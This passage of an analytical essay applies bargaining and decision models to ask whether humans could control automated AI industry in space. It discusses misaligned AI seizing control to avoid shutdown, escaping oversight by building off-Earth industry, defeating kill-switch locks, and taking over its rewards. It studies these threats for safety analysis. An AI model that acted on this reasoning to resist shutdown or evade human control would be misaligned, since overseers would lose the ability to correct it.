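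Punishment works best on those who have something to lose and can't move it. Schelling mentions the Vikings, who could raid an English farm and sail away before an army arrived. Once they settled in England, they had fields and towns that an enemy could burn, and they seem to have been most peaceable where they had homes and families. A large factory on an asteroid is also immobile, so its owner or the AI system running it might obey to keep it. A fleet of small mining craft would be harder to punish because, like the raiders, it could leave.

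Machines are harder to threaten than people. Imprisonment would not deter a mining robot, and an AI system with copies elsewhere may lose little if someone destroys one of them. A government can still punish the machines' human owners if they live on Earth. If an AI system acts for itself, the government has to know what the system values, such as its equipment or supplies, and threaten that.

Agents who reliably obey make the other three tasks less important. Machines have advantages here because they don't get homesick, take bribes or run businesses on the side. Their obedience also need not weaken with distance, as long as nothing changes their software. But a flaw in one machine is likely to be in all its copies, so thousands could fail in the same way at once. Human agents vary more, and some will report the others. They may also refuse cruel orders, which protects everyone else from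 the people in charge.

### Signals and journeys

Suppose a government on Earth suspects that an automated plant is making something forbidden, and it has a rocket and an inspector, human or robotic, ready to go. It can radio the plant at once, but a visit has to wait until the planets line up, which happens about every 26 months for Mars and every 15 months for Ceres, the largest body in the asteroid belt. The table uses the slow routes that need the least fuel. The last column is based on the plant doubling in size every year, the pace Binder estimates for a fully automated industry on Earth.

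| Place | Signal, there and back | Journey, one way | Longest wait for a visit | Growth of the plant during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | under a second | 3 hours to a day | about 2 days | under 1 percent |
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 3 to 4 days | about 5 days | about 1 percent |
| Mars | 6 to 44 minutes | 8.5 months | 34 months | 7-fold |
| Ceres | 26 to 66 minutes | 16 months | 31 months | 6-fold |

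All four tasks are feasible in low Earth orbit. An operator can watch a satellite continuously, inspect it within days and disable it if necessary, so it hardly matters whether its software is loyal. The same is largely true of the Moon, where operators can steer robots from Earth and an inspector could arrive within about four days.

Observation still works on Mars, since a picture that is 22 minutes old is good enough for most purposes, but inspection and punishment might take almost three years. By then the plant could be seven times its original size, so a force that was large enough when it left could be too small when it arrived. If the plant doubled every seven or eight months, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's model of Mercury, it would grow more than 20-fold in that time. If it grew by 2 percent a year, it would be only 6 percent larger and the delay would hardly matter. Control therefore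 depends on how fast the industry grows as well as how far away it is.

The figures for Ceres look slightly better than those for Mars because launch opportunities are more frequent, but actual journeys to the belt have taken much longer. NASA's Dawn spacecraft needed almost four years to reach its first asteroid, partly because its engine was efficient but weak. The belt is a ring about 2.5 billion kilometers around, so an inspector at Ceres could be farther from another mine than Earth is. Telescopes could watch the largest sites, and a government could inspect a few of them every several years. For everything else, it would have to trust the machines or put pressure on their owners.

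More powerful rockets would shorten all these journeys. Governments could also keep inspectors permanently in orbit around Mars, which would serve as a forward base in Boulding's sense. People stationed there would need the heavy support described earlier, so most of the inspectors would probably be machines too. Governments would then have to make sure that these machines obeyed.

### Rule through chartered companies

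European governments faced similar delays when they ruled through trading companies. In the 18th century, a letter from London to Calcutta took about six months. A radio message to Mars is at least 10,000 times as fast, but a ship carrying soldiers reached Bengal somewhat sooner than a spacecraft on a fuel-saving route would reach Mars. People who control machines in space will therefore know far more than the companies' directors did, but they won't be able to intervene any faster.

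Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compare today's space industry with the English and Dutch East India companies. The English company, chartered in 1600, could make treaties, govern territory, run courts and wage war. Its Dutch rival, the VOC, had a monopoly on Dutch trade in Asia. Governments gained influence overseas cheaply and could deny responsibility for what the companies did, but the companies sometimes worked against their own governments. The VOC conspired to undermine Dutch diplomacy with Portugal, and for decades it resisted settling a dispute over its killing of English company employees on the island of Ambon.

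The British state took control back slowly:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1693 | An investigation found that the company had bribed members of Parliament, but Parliament rejected a takeover by the Crown |
| 1773 | Parliament introduced a governor-general appointed by the government |
| 1783 | A bill to replace the company's government of India failed in the House of Lords |
| 1813 | Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India |
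| 1858 | The government took over the company's territories |

Distance explains only part of this delay. Nearly a quarter of the members of Parliament in 1693 owned company stock, which would have collapsed in value after a takeover. When a banking crisis in 1772 made it hard for the company to borrow, leading politicians thought its failure could ruin the empire. Marcuzzi and Terzi also stress rivalry between countries, since a government that restrained its own company risked losing trade to a foreign one. They expect the same pressures in space. SpaceX launched close to 80 percent of the world's payload mass in 2025, which gave Elon Musk leverage over the US government without leaving Earth. That June, during a public quarrel with President Trump over SpaceX's government contracts, Musk threatened to retire the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts to the space station, though he soon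 withdrew the threat.

The companies' history can support either side of the argument about space. The British government let a private company run much of India for decades, which did great harm to the people who lived there. But the government never lost the ability to take over, because the company's charter, directors, shareholders and lenders were all in London. The English Crown lacked that hold over the Massachusetts Bay Company, whose leaders carried their charter to New England in 1630 and began holding the company's meetings there. The Crown needed until 1684 to get the charter canceled. Settlers in America later won full independence with French help. Schelling doubts that a two-country model like Boulding's can explain how. A distant industry might likewise become independent with the support of a rival power on Earth.

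Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge that space has no native population to conquer or tax, but they don't think this changes how companies accumulate power. The lack of a population probably does change how soon a company could defy its government. The East India Company gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765, which gave it a large income that did not come from customers in Britain. A space company has nobody to tax, so it will depend on customers and investors at home for longer. That dependence would end if robots could build and maintain everything the company needed.

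The comparison is weakest for the agents themselves. The East India Company's employees signed contracts backed by a money bond, and most hoped to retire to Britain with a fortune. They had families and property there, and creditors who could sue them. Even the most powerful had to answer for what they did in India. Parliament investigated Robert Clive, who had conquered Bengal, and later tried Warren Hastings, the first governor-general, for seven years before acquitting him.

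Unlike Clive and Hastings, an AI system in the asteroid belt would have no personal ties to Earth, such as family or plans to retire there. If it obeys human owners, those owners do have such ties, and the history of the companies is a fairly good guide. If it pursues its own goals, that history probably makes control look easier than it would be. However, much of the companies' trouble came from employees who traded on their own account or took bribes to get rich at home. The ties that made these employees punishable also gave them reasons to cheat, which well-designed machines would not have.

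### When remote machines extend control

Uncrewed spacecraft are the best evidence against the fifth premise. Nobody could do anything on Mars until machines got there. Engineers on Earth now steer rovers on Mars and maintain Voyager 1, which is billions of kilometers away.

Spacecraft can inspect and strike as well. NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought material from the asteroid Bennu to Earth in 2023, seven years after launch. In 2022 another NASA spacecraft, DART, hit a small asteroid about 11 million kilometers from Earth after a ten-month flight and shortened the asteroid's orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. DART steered itself for the last four hours because the target was too small to pick out until about an hour before impact, and controllers on Earth could not have reacted in time. On this view, machines extend human reach as ships once did, and sending more of them gives people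 more control.

These examples are convincing only for the kinds of machines that people have sent so far. A probe like Voyager can't build copies of itself or replace the radio that receives its orders. Nobody is trying to take it over, and waiting a day for instructions does no serious harm. OSIRIS-REx and DART were sent to asteroids, which can't conceal anything or evade a spacecraft.

An automated industry would stay under human control if it met similar conditions. Its operators would need a radio command to stop it that neither the machines nor an intruder could disable. Someone would have to check its reports with instruments it did not control. It would also have to grow slowly enough that inspectors could still deal with whatever they found on arrival. A lunar factory could meet all these conditions with fairly ordinary engineering. A plant in the asteroid belt that doubled every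 year would fail the last condition unless inspectors were already nearby.

Engineers could partly make up for the distance by designing a plant to shut down unless it received a new coded permission every month. The code would take about half an hour to reach Ceres, and a government could stop the plant by withholding it, without sending a ship. This lock would work only until the plant could replace it, which a plant that made its own control chips might eventually be able to do. The owners might not want the lock, because a broken antenna could shut down a working plant.

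## How dependence and threats set the human share

People gain bargaining power from a coded lock on a distant plant and from the plant's need for workers or parts from Earth. Mohseni's model combines threats and dependence in one calculation and gives the conditions under which people would live at least as well as they did before AI. Here "the AI" can also mean its owners.

### The parts of the model

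People and the AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. How well off people are, which economists call their payoff, is

u = 1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. More resources always help people, but each addition helps less than the one before. Before AI, people had everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. This is the baseline. AI makes people more productive, so they can reach the baseline with a smaller share, equal to 1/s. If s rises to 10, they need a tenth of the resources.

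The AI's output is its share of the resources times its capability, κ. To produce that much, it has to leave people enough resources to keep working and maintain their institutions. Mohseni sets this minimum at 5 percent of resources in several examples. If the AI leaves them less, its output is multiplied by θ, a fraction that represents its independence. When θ is 0.95, the AI loses only 5 percent of its output if people stop cooperating.

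The AI tries to maximize a weighted average of its own output and people's payoff. The weight on people's payoff, α, is its alignment. An AI with zero alignment gives people only what it needs to.

If bargaining fails, people lose a fraction δ of their baseline payoff, either in a war or because machines outbid them for land and energy. The AI also loses a fraction γ of the output it could produce with all the resources and full human cooperation.

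The model predicts the agreement with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the share that maximizes

(people's payoff − their disagreement point)^(1−p) × (AI's payoff − its disagreement point)^p

Here p is the AI's bargaining power in the narrow sense, which comes from advantages such as greater patience or speed, and 0.5 means the two sides have equal power. In that case, this is the only rule that meets four conditions listed in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Under it, nothing is wasted, identical parties get equal payoffs, the units used to measure each payoff don't affect the outcome, and neither does removing an option that nobody would have chosen.

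That proof doesn't strictly cover Mohseni's model, because the AI's output jumps when people get enough to keep working. But Mohseni tried two other rules and got similar results. Once independence passed 0.8, the median alignment needed to keep people at their baseline was between 0.96 and 0.97 under all three rules.

### Why people can end up worse off than before

Suppose that human productivity is 10, that the AI has zero alignment and could produce half its output alone, and that people would lose half their baseline payoff if talks failed. Their disagreement point is then 0.32, well below the baseline of 0.63. The agreement depends on the AI's bargaining power:

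| AI's bargaining power | People's share of resources | People's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 7.7% | 0.53 |
| Close to 1 | 5% | 0.39 |

People accept all three deals because each gives them more than 0.32. But only the first leaves them better off than before AI, even though the AI depends on them for half its output in all three. Nash's theory does not include what either side had before they met. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power gives people just enough to keep them working, or just enough to match their disagreement point if that is higher.

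People can therefore fall below their baseline long before the AI can do without them. Mohseni simulated a path on which an AI with zero alignment gains capability, independence and bargaining power together, and people need a third of the resources. People dropped below their baseline when the AI's independence was about 0.34, although a share that would have suited both sides existed until independence reached 0.67. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions and found that a share that suited both sides existed in 62 percent of them, but bargaining without any alignment left both better off in only 37 percent. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

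### The leverage condition

An AI with zero alignment will leave people at or above their baseline only if

share people need < (1 − θ) + γ

The right-hand side is people's leverage, which is the AI's dependence on them plus the losses they can impose on it. Suppose the AI would produce 100 units with all the resources and full cooperation, or 95 alone, and people could destroy 10 of those 95. If talks failed, the AI would have 85 units, so it would give up at most 15 to reach a deal.

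If people need a tenth of the resources and the AI is 95 percent independent, dependence alone gives them leverage of 0.05, which is too little. A threat worth a tenth of the AI's output raises it to 0.15, which is enough.

Capability doesn't appear in the condition, because an AI that is a thousand times as capable produces a thousand times as much both with people and without them. Capability still matters indirectly, because a more capable AI will probably be more independent, and the same amount of damage will be a smaller fraction of its output. Mohseni assumes both trends and doesn't derive them from the model.

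Meeting the condition makes a good enough deal possible but does not guarantee it. In the example with the threat, suppose both sides have equal bargaining power. If people would lose a fifth of their baseline payoff in a conflict, they get 10.7 percent of the resources, just above the tenth they need. If they would lose half, they get 8.7 percent, which is too little. A threat is therefore worth more to people who could get through the conflict themselves.

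Like the baker who has to use the miller's road, an AI that gives in to a threat would be better off if the other party didn't exist. It keeps 90 units after giving people a tenth of the resources, but would have 95 without them. It therefore has a reason to disarm them or move out of their reach. It would not have this reason if it needed them enough.

The AI also has to believe the threat. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that makes paperclips and can either buy zinc from people or steal it. People punish theft only if they lose less from the punishment than from the theft. If shutting down automated power stations would also black out cities, an AI could probably take small amounts without being punished. Anything on Earth that people could disrupt is likely to be something they use themselves.

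### When people can reach only Earth

Mohseni's paper doesn't deal with distance, but a simple extension can. It is only an illustration, not one of Mohseni's results. Suppose the AI is fully independent and people can shut down all of its industry on Earth but none of it elsewhere. The two parts start out equal, the part on Earth stays the same size, and the part beyond Earth keeps doubling:

| Doublings | Industry on Earth | Industry beyond Earth | Share people can shut down |
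|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 1/17 |

If people need a tenth of all resources, threatening a shutdown is enough to secure that share through the third doubling of industry beyond Earth, when they can shut down 11 percent of the industry. After the fourth doubling, they can shut down only 6 percent, so the threat alone no longer works. Four doublings would take four years if industry beyond Earth doubled annually, as Binder thinks fully automated industry on Earth could, or 140 years if it grew by 2 percent a year.

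Small changes in the assumptions change the date only slightly. If the AI were 95 percent independent, its remaining dependence would keep people's leverage above a tenth for one more doubling. If people could shut down only half of Earth's industry, the threat would fail at the second doubling.

The assumption that people still need a tenth of the total matters much more, because the total grows from 2 units to 17. If they need only a tenth of the original total, or 0.2 units, the threat would keep working, because the AI would still give up 0.2 units to save 1, however much it owned elsewhere. Growth beyond Earth therefore weakens people's claim to a share of the new wealth more than it weakens their hold on their old standard of living. They could lose that too if the AI defended the industry on Earth or moved it away, and with 16 units elsewhere it would probably have the resources to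 do either.

### How much alignment could replace leverage

Once the AI is fully independent and people can't threaten it, everything they get is a loss to an AI with zero alignment. An aligned AI might accept the loss because it values what people gain. To bring people back to their baseline, it gives up output equal to its capability times the share they need, and they gain 0.63. It needs alignment of at least

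α = κx / (κx + 0.63)

where x is the share people need. If that is a tenth, the requirement rises quickly with capability:

| Capability | Least alignment needed | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.996 |

At a capability of 10, the AI gives up one unit of output to raise people's payoff by 0.63. At 1,000, it gives up 100 units for the same gain. To accept that trade, it has to value a unit of human payoff about 158 times as much as a unit of its own output.

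The exact figures mean little because they depend on the units used to measure the AI's output. Mohseni relies only on the trend, which itself depends on the premise of insatiable goals. Under this premise, as AI becomes more capable, the value it gets from extra resources grows without limit relative to what those resources are worth to people at their baseline.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists are less worried because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The economics writer Noah Smith gives an example in his Noahpinion essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. A certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value doing a doctor's work or $2,000 doing an electrical engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 in the same time. The computers should still do the engineering and leave medicine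 to the human, because using them for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

In Mohseni's terms, comparative advantage means that independence is below 1, but it doesn't determine how far below. The computers in the example produce $2,000 alone and $2,200 with the doctor, so independence is 0.91. The doctor adds 9 percent of the total, slightly less than the tenth that people need in the earlier examples. With 100 times as much computing, a single doctor would add 0.1 percent. People who can replace one another may receive less than they add, because they can undercut each other.

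Smith concludes, more cautiously than the title suggests, that comparative advantage protects wages if something limits AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of chips. Shortages of energy and land don't give the same protection, because people need them too, and AI owners who could easily turn more energy into more AI might outbid people for food and fuel. Smith doubts that this will happen soon, because chip factories are expensive, but favors laws to keep data centers from using too much energy and land.

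Horses were in a similar position. They kept their comparative advantage in pulling things, but the city land and human labor they needed became more valuable in other uses. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a harsher example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the inhabitants, but the inhabitants' labor was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

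Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* that a person has to earn enough to eat, while a competing machine has to earn only its own upkeep. If land and energy are scarce, competition could push wages toward the cost of that upkeep. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

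The difference in upkeep is much larger beyond Earth. Even with very cheap rockets, launching supplies for one worker in low Earth orbit would cost about $1.8 million a year. Someone whose work saved $100,000 of computing a year could find a job on Earth but not in orbit. Comparative advantage might therefore keep people employed by a space industry without giving them a reason to be in space.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. Each worker's wage would settle at or below the cost of the computing that could replace them, but average wages would be higher than before AI if computing and human skill were the only scarce inputs. If average wages were lower, moving some workers to a zone without AI, where they would produce as they did before, could raise output. This argument fails if the zone also needs land and energy, because it would have to compete for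 them with automated industry. Restrepo replies that people also own the land and energy and would earn more from them. But that assumes they can keep their property, and they need leverage to do so.

Even good wages would not give people much leverage. Restrepo expects labor's share of income to approach zero as computing grows. In this model, computers and people eventually contribute separately to output, so labor's share is about the fraction of output the economy would lose if everyone stopped working. Replacing a human brain might take 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and, based on a 2023 estimate, the world's computers could do about 10²¹. On those figures, labor's share would fall to a tenth after computing power doubled about 20 to 26 times. It could happen sooner, because an AI system may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

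Other economic models also suggest that independence will rise. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages stay high while labor is scarce relative to capital, then fall steeply once people and machines become interchangeable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will keep an advantage in unfamiliar situations where nobody knows the odds, but calls that advantage "strictly provisional." But the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite decades of automation, partly because people found new kinds of work. If they keep finding work that AI can't do as cheaply, independence may never reach 1.

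### Competition among AIs

Rival AIs might compete for people's help by offering them more. In Mohseni's model, this can raise people's share to at most the value of their cooperation, 1 − θ, because beyond that point the winning AI would do better alone. At 95 percent independence (θ = 0.95), people get at most 5 percent, however many AIs compete. Copies of one model might also bargain as a single party instead of competing.

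Thompson thinks competition could restrain even an AI that is too strong to punish. If the AI takes all of people's zinc, they move some of their production to a rival's territory, and it gets less zinc from then on. It does better to take a moderate amount each year if

d(S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets in the year it takes everything, s is what it gets in each later year, T is what it gets each year by taking less, and d is how much it values next year's zinc relative to this year's. If S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20, the AI holds back as long as it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's.

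The same formula applies if people can't leave. An AI with no rivals would tax people instead of ruining them, because ruined people produce less. Thompson argues that even an AI with only one chance to steal might pay for zinc in advance, because otherwise people could refuse to produce more than they need for themselves.

All these results depend on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson expects it to, because of comparative advantage. But a fully independent AI would gain nothing by waiting for next year's zinc, and might prefer to have the land around the mine. People also need somewhere to move to. They could sell to a rival industry in the asteroid belt, but few could afford to live there.

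The two models also set different standards. Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they live as well as before. An AI that still partly needed people might tax them heavily for centuries, which would fit both models.

Competition could also favor AIs that give people less. Suppose aligned AIs give people a tenth of their resources, misaligned ones give nothing, and both grow in proportion to what they keep. Mohseni shows that the misaligned ones spread unless they expect to lose at least a tenth of their resources to penalties. Monitors who caught them half the time and took 30 percent of their resources would be enough, since the expected penalty would be 15 percent. But if the monitors came from the same population of AIs, they would catch fewer as misalignment spread. Once a third of the AIs were misaligned, misalignment would spread to the rest. Penalties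 would be harder to impose beyond Earth, where an inspector might arrive years late.

### Cheap needs and insatiable goals

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that being able to spare Earth's sunlight would not give a superintelligence a reason to do so. Earth receives so little of the Sun's light that an industry using the rest might easily do without Earth's share. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion, which Arnault could easily afford but has no reason to pay. Mohseni likewise accepts that growth would shrink the share of resources needed to support people, but it would not make an AI with zero alignment want to support them.

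Growth also doesn't make an AI more generous if it values every additional paperclip equally. Even after the AI had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the sunlight that reaches Earth could make just as many paperclips as before, so the AI would have to be just as aligned to spare it.

Much less alignment is needed if the AI's goals can be satisfied. Suppose that owning everything is worth only 1 to the AI, on the same scale as people's payoff, no matter how much there is to own. Leaving people a tenth of everything would then require alignment of at least 0.14, and leaving them only Earth's sunlight would require alignment of about one part in a billion. In Mohseni's least favorable cases, where the AI is independent and has strong bargaining power and people would lose a lot in a conflict, the median alignment needed is 0.98 if the value of the AI's goal grows with its capability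 and 0.51 if it doesn't.

Better technology for people could help in a similar way. If human productivity rose as fast as the AI's capability, the minimum in the earlier table would stay at 0.61 beyond a capability of 10 instead of climbing toward 1. But Mohseni notes that people will always need some land, food and energy.

Part of the case for insatiable goals comes from instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and power help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the leading defenses of this idea don't establish a version strong enough to show that AI would disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea but doubts that it predicts much, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without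 knowing the agent's goals. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which could include whoever ran a self-sufficient industry across the solar system. But an agent can find resources useful without wanting an unlimited amount of them.

Developers might be able to train AI systems to have more modest goals. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by Forethought, proposes training them to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In one example, an AI thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and a 51 percent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. Offering it about $394, or 10 cents a day, would persuade it to cooperate. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends that developers satisfy some of an AI's unintended preferences when doing so is safe and takes few resources.

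Small payments deter an AI from rebelling only if it thinks people are more likely to pay than a rebellion is to succeed. An AI that was almost certain of winning would rebel anyway, and an AI whose industry was beyond people's reach might be that certain. Developers would probably have to instill modest goals in the AI, and make any deals that depend on those goals, before its industry became independent.

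Besides food and sunlight, people may want to be able to correct the AI. Mohseni finds that the AI then needs some alignment to accept this, even when its goals are easy to satisfy, because correction would interfere with those goals. Suppose people care equally about control and consumption, and full control would give them a 50 percent chance of correcting an AI that had otherwise achieved its goal completely. The AI would need alignment of at least 0.5 to accept this, however capable it was. If the chance were 90 percent, it would need at least 0.64, so an AI must be more aligned to accept more effective oversight.

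## Whether machines that can leave would let humans be

An industry that can do without people could probably do without Earth too. If its machines worked better in open space than on a cloudy planet where people already use much of the land, machines and people would have less to fight over. On this hopeful reading, asymmetric habitability takes away people's leverage but also removes much of the reason to harm them.

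### When an AI would fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that people might shut down. The AI earns a reward of 1 in every period it keeps running, and in every period people shut it down for good with probability p. Its discount factor, γ, measures patience. At 0.99, a reward in the next period is worth 99 percent as much as the same reward now. If the AI cooperates forever, its expected rewards are worth

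1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

It can instead seize control immediately. That costs C and the first period's reward, but nobody can shut it down afterward, so seizing control is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth about 50.3 and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost. The AI would therefore fight if fighting cost less than about 48.7 periods' worth of reward. The same formulas give these limits for other cases:

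| Chance of shutdown per period | Most the AI would pay to fight, γ = 0.99 | Most the AI would pay to fight, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.7 | 908 |
| 0.1% | 8.0 | 499 |
| 0.01% | about 0 | 90 |
| 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

In this model, the AI has a reason to fight only because people can shut it down. If they could never do so, seizing control would waste a period's reward. An off switch protects people, but it also gives a misaligned AI a motive to attack them. An aligned AI has no such motive, because harming people would be extremely bad by its own standards.

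Saklakov then lets people choose between trusting the AI and shutting it down first. If the AI would gain or break even by fighting, people who know this will shut it down first, so there is no stable peace. If it would lose by fighting, mutual trust is stable, since neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But people who wrongly expect an attack might still shut the AI down.

The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look too attractive. If a failed takeover led to permanent shutdown, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent shutdown risk would need about a 51 percent chance of success to prefer fighting, even if fighting had no other downside. At a risk of 0.1 percent, it would need a 92 percent chance. The model also holds the risk of shutdown fixed, although people who fully trusted the AI would not plan to shut it down.

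### How a way out changes the choice

Potapov argues that Saklakov's AI has a third option. It can cooperate while it builds up industry beyond Earth in stages, and become safe from shutdown without a fight. This would change every term in the model:

- The risk of shutdown would fall as computers and power plants moved out of people's reach.
- Fighting early would cost more, because it would cut the AI off from factories it still needed.
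- Cooperating would bring higher rewards, because the AI would keep its access to Earth's equipment and money.
- Patience, which favors fighting in Saklakov's model, could favor cooperation, because a patient AI could wait for independence.

Potapov's argument is qualitative, but Saklakov's formulas can put rough numbers on the first of these changes. Suppose that a period is a year, the discount factor is 0.99, and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent a year until the AI's industry is out of reach and zero after that. This is only an illustration, not a result from either paper:

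| Years until the AI is out of reach | Most it would pay to fight now |
|---|---|
| Never | 48.7 |
| 100 | 42.1 |
| 30 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 8.1 |

Being able to leave therefore reduces the AI's reason to fight, but not by much if leaving is slow. If independence took several decades to a century, as Potapov expects, the losses the AI would accept would fall by between a seventh and a little over half. Faster growth beyond Earth would weaken people's leverage but make peace more likely.

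The danger is that an AI could have little to lose from fighting before it was out of reach. An AI that was ten years from safety and had stockpiled enough spare parts to cut its losses from fighting to 5 would still attack. People would also have a reason to act while they could, because they would know they were about to lose the ability to shut it down. Potapov accepts that neither side can reliably promise to keep cooperating, but hopes that people who understand the AI's alternative will be less inclined to strike first. Nobody has estimated which effect would be stronger.

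Some motives for conflict have little to do with resources. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding behavior that people approve of, and such a system might try to take control of the rewards. More mines in the asteroid belt would not remove that motive. Potapov acknowledges that this problem becomes more important as people supervise distant machines less closely.

### Separate niches

In 1934 the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause put two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same flask with the same food, and one died out. In later experiments a different pair coexisted, because one fed on bacteria in the water and the other on yeast at the bottom. In *The Limits to AIs*, an essay written with the AI model Claude, Bardi expects people and machines to coexist in a similar way.

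Bardi compares the boundary between machine and human territory to a treeline. Trees usually outcompete grass for sunlight, but grass can grow higher up a mountain than trees can. Machines would occupy space and the deserts, where solar panels work best, and leave people the cloudy forests and high latitudes. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 percent of ice-free land is poor for solar panels but decent for people. The people living there would be fewer and probably poorer, because earlier mining would have used up the best ores.

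Grass is safe above the treeline because trees can't live there. Joseph Connell's 1961 study of barnacles on a Scottish shore found the same kind of refuge, with the weaker species surviving high on the rocks, where the stronger one dried out. People have no such refuge from machines, which can work almost anywhere people can live. A solar panel in Norway still works, even if it produces less than one in the Sahara. Machines would therefore leave the cloudy land alone only while they had cheaper places to expand.

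### The price of sparing Earth

Even when two sides want the same thing, fighting may not be worthwhile. Barnett argues that a powerful party doesn't automatically wipe out a weaker one, because it chooses the easiest way to get what it wants. Eradicating mosquitoes would be very difficult and would damage the environment. If mosquitoes could agree to stop biting, people would gladly feed them stored animal blood instead, which would be easier. People can't negotiate with mosquitoes, but people and AIs can at least talk to each other. However, people also drained many marshes where mosquitoes lived because they wanted the land, and an agreement to stop biting wouldn't have prevented that.

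The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people treat factory-farmed animals badly because they get something out of them, while a highly advanced AI would get nothing out of people and so would have no reason to exploit them. It adds that keeping people alive would take few resources. The essay acknowledges that species under threat today tend to be the ones that take a lot of resources to preserve, so its argument requires an AI that cares about people at least slightly. One commenter calls this balance fragile because slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would lead the AI to share power.

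Others doubt that developers will manage to instill even that much concern. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the horse population fell by more than 80 percent from its peak around 1910. People kept the remaining horses because they still found them useful or liked them. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* predicts more optimistically that an AI would most likely cooperate with people, avoid them or ignore them, because parties with conflicting goals have often coexisted. But many of those parties needed each other or couldn't win easily, whereas an AI might not need people and might be able to defeat them easily.

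An AI that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could spare Earth by leaving a gap. Earth's share of the sunlight is

(R / 2d)²

where R is Earth's radius (6,371 kilometers) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million kilometers). That comes to about one part in 2.2 billion. If the industry were still doubling every year, losing that share of its output would delay it by about a fiftieth of a second. Over a billion years, the lost light would add up to about five months of the Sun's output.

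Yudkowsky argues that an indifferent AI still wouldn't give up even this little sunlight unless people could use it to make something worth more to the AI than what it could make itself. He also thinks the size of the solar system is almost irrelevant. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could support them without using the rest of the solar system.

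This argument is convincing for an AI that doesn't care about people at all, but if it cares even slightly, it matters a great deal that sparing Earth would take so little of the Sun's output. The world spends somewhat more than a tenth of a percent of its income on protecting nature, and the same share of the Sun's output would be over two million times what Earth receives. An AI with insatiable goals would have to care more. A small threat could also be enough to deter an AI from taking Earth's sunlight. If people could destroy more than one in 2.2 billion of its solar collectors in response, it would lose more sunlight than it gained, though an AI that could surround the Sun could probably also stop their rockets.

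Sparing Earth would mean giving up a much larger share of an AI's resources early on, because industry would start here, where the mines, factories and power lines are. The sunlight that reaches Earth would exceed all the power collected elsewhere until industry beyond Earth used about 8,500 times as much power as people use today. That sunlight would still equal nearly 1 percent of total energy use after 20 doublings from today's level. An AI in a hurry might therefore use up Earth even if it would have been happy to spare it later. The discussion below *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* raises the possibility that an AI that cared only slightly about humanity's survival could clear the planet, killing everyone alive today, and still preserve humanity by recreating people later from genetic data and archives.

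*On Eating the Sun* suggests that leaving the Sun alone for Earth's sake would later require an AI to give up a great deal of matter. The Sun contains most of the mass within four light-years, so an AI might want to take it apart. But Earth needs only a little of the Sun's light, and a reactor that fused about 270 kilograms of hydrogen a second could supply as much.

An AI might also see Earth as a source of threats, because even if people could no longer reach its mine in the asteroid belt, they could build another AI able to reach it. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody. Its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Likewise, if one AI left for space, people would probably replace it, and some of the replacements might stay. An AI can also do both, by sending a copy of itself to the belt while it keeps running on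 Earth.

An AI in the belt might therefore want to stop people from building rivals. By Barnett's reasoning, it would choose the method that used the fewest resources. Close surveillance might take fewer resources than killing people, but it would leave them much less free.

### Who gets to leave

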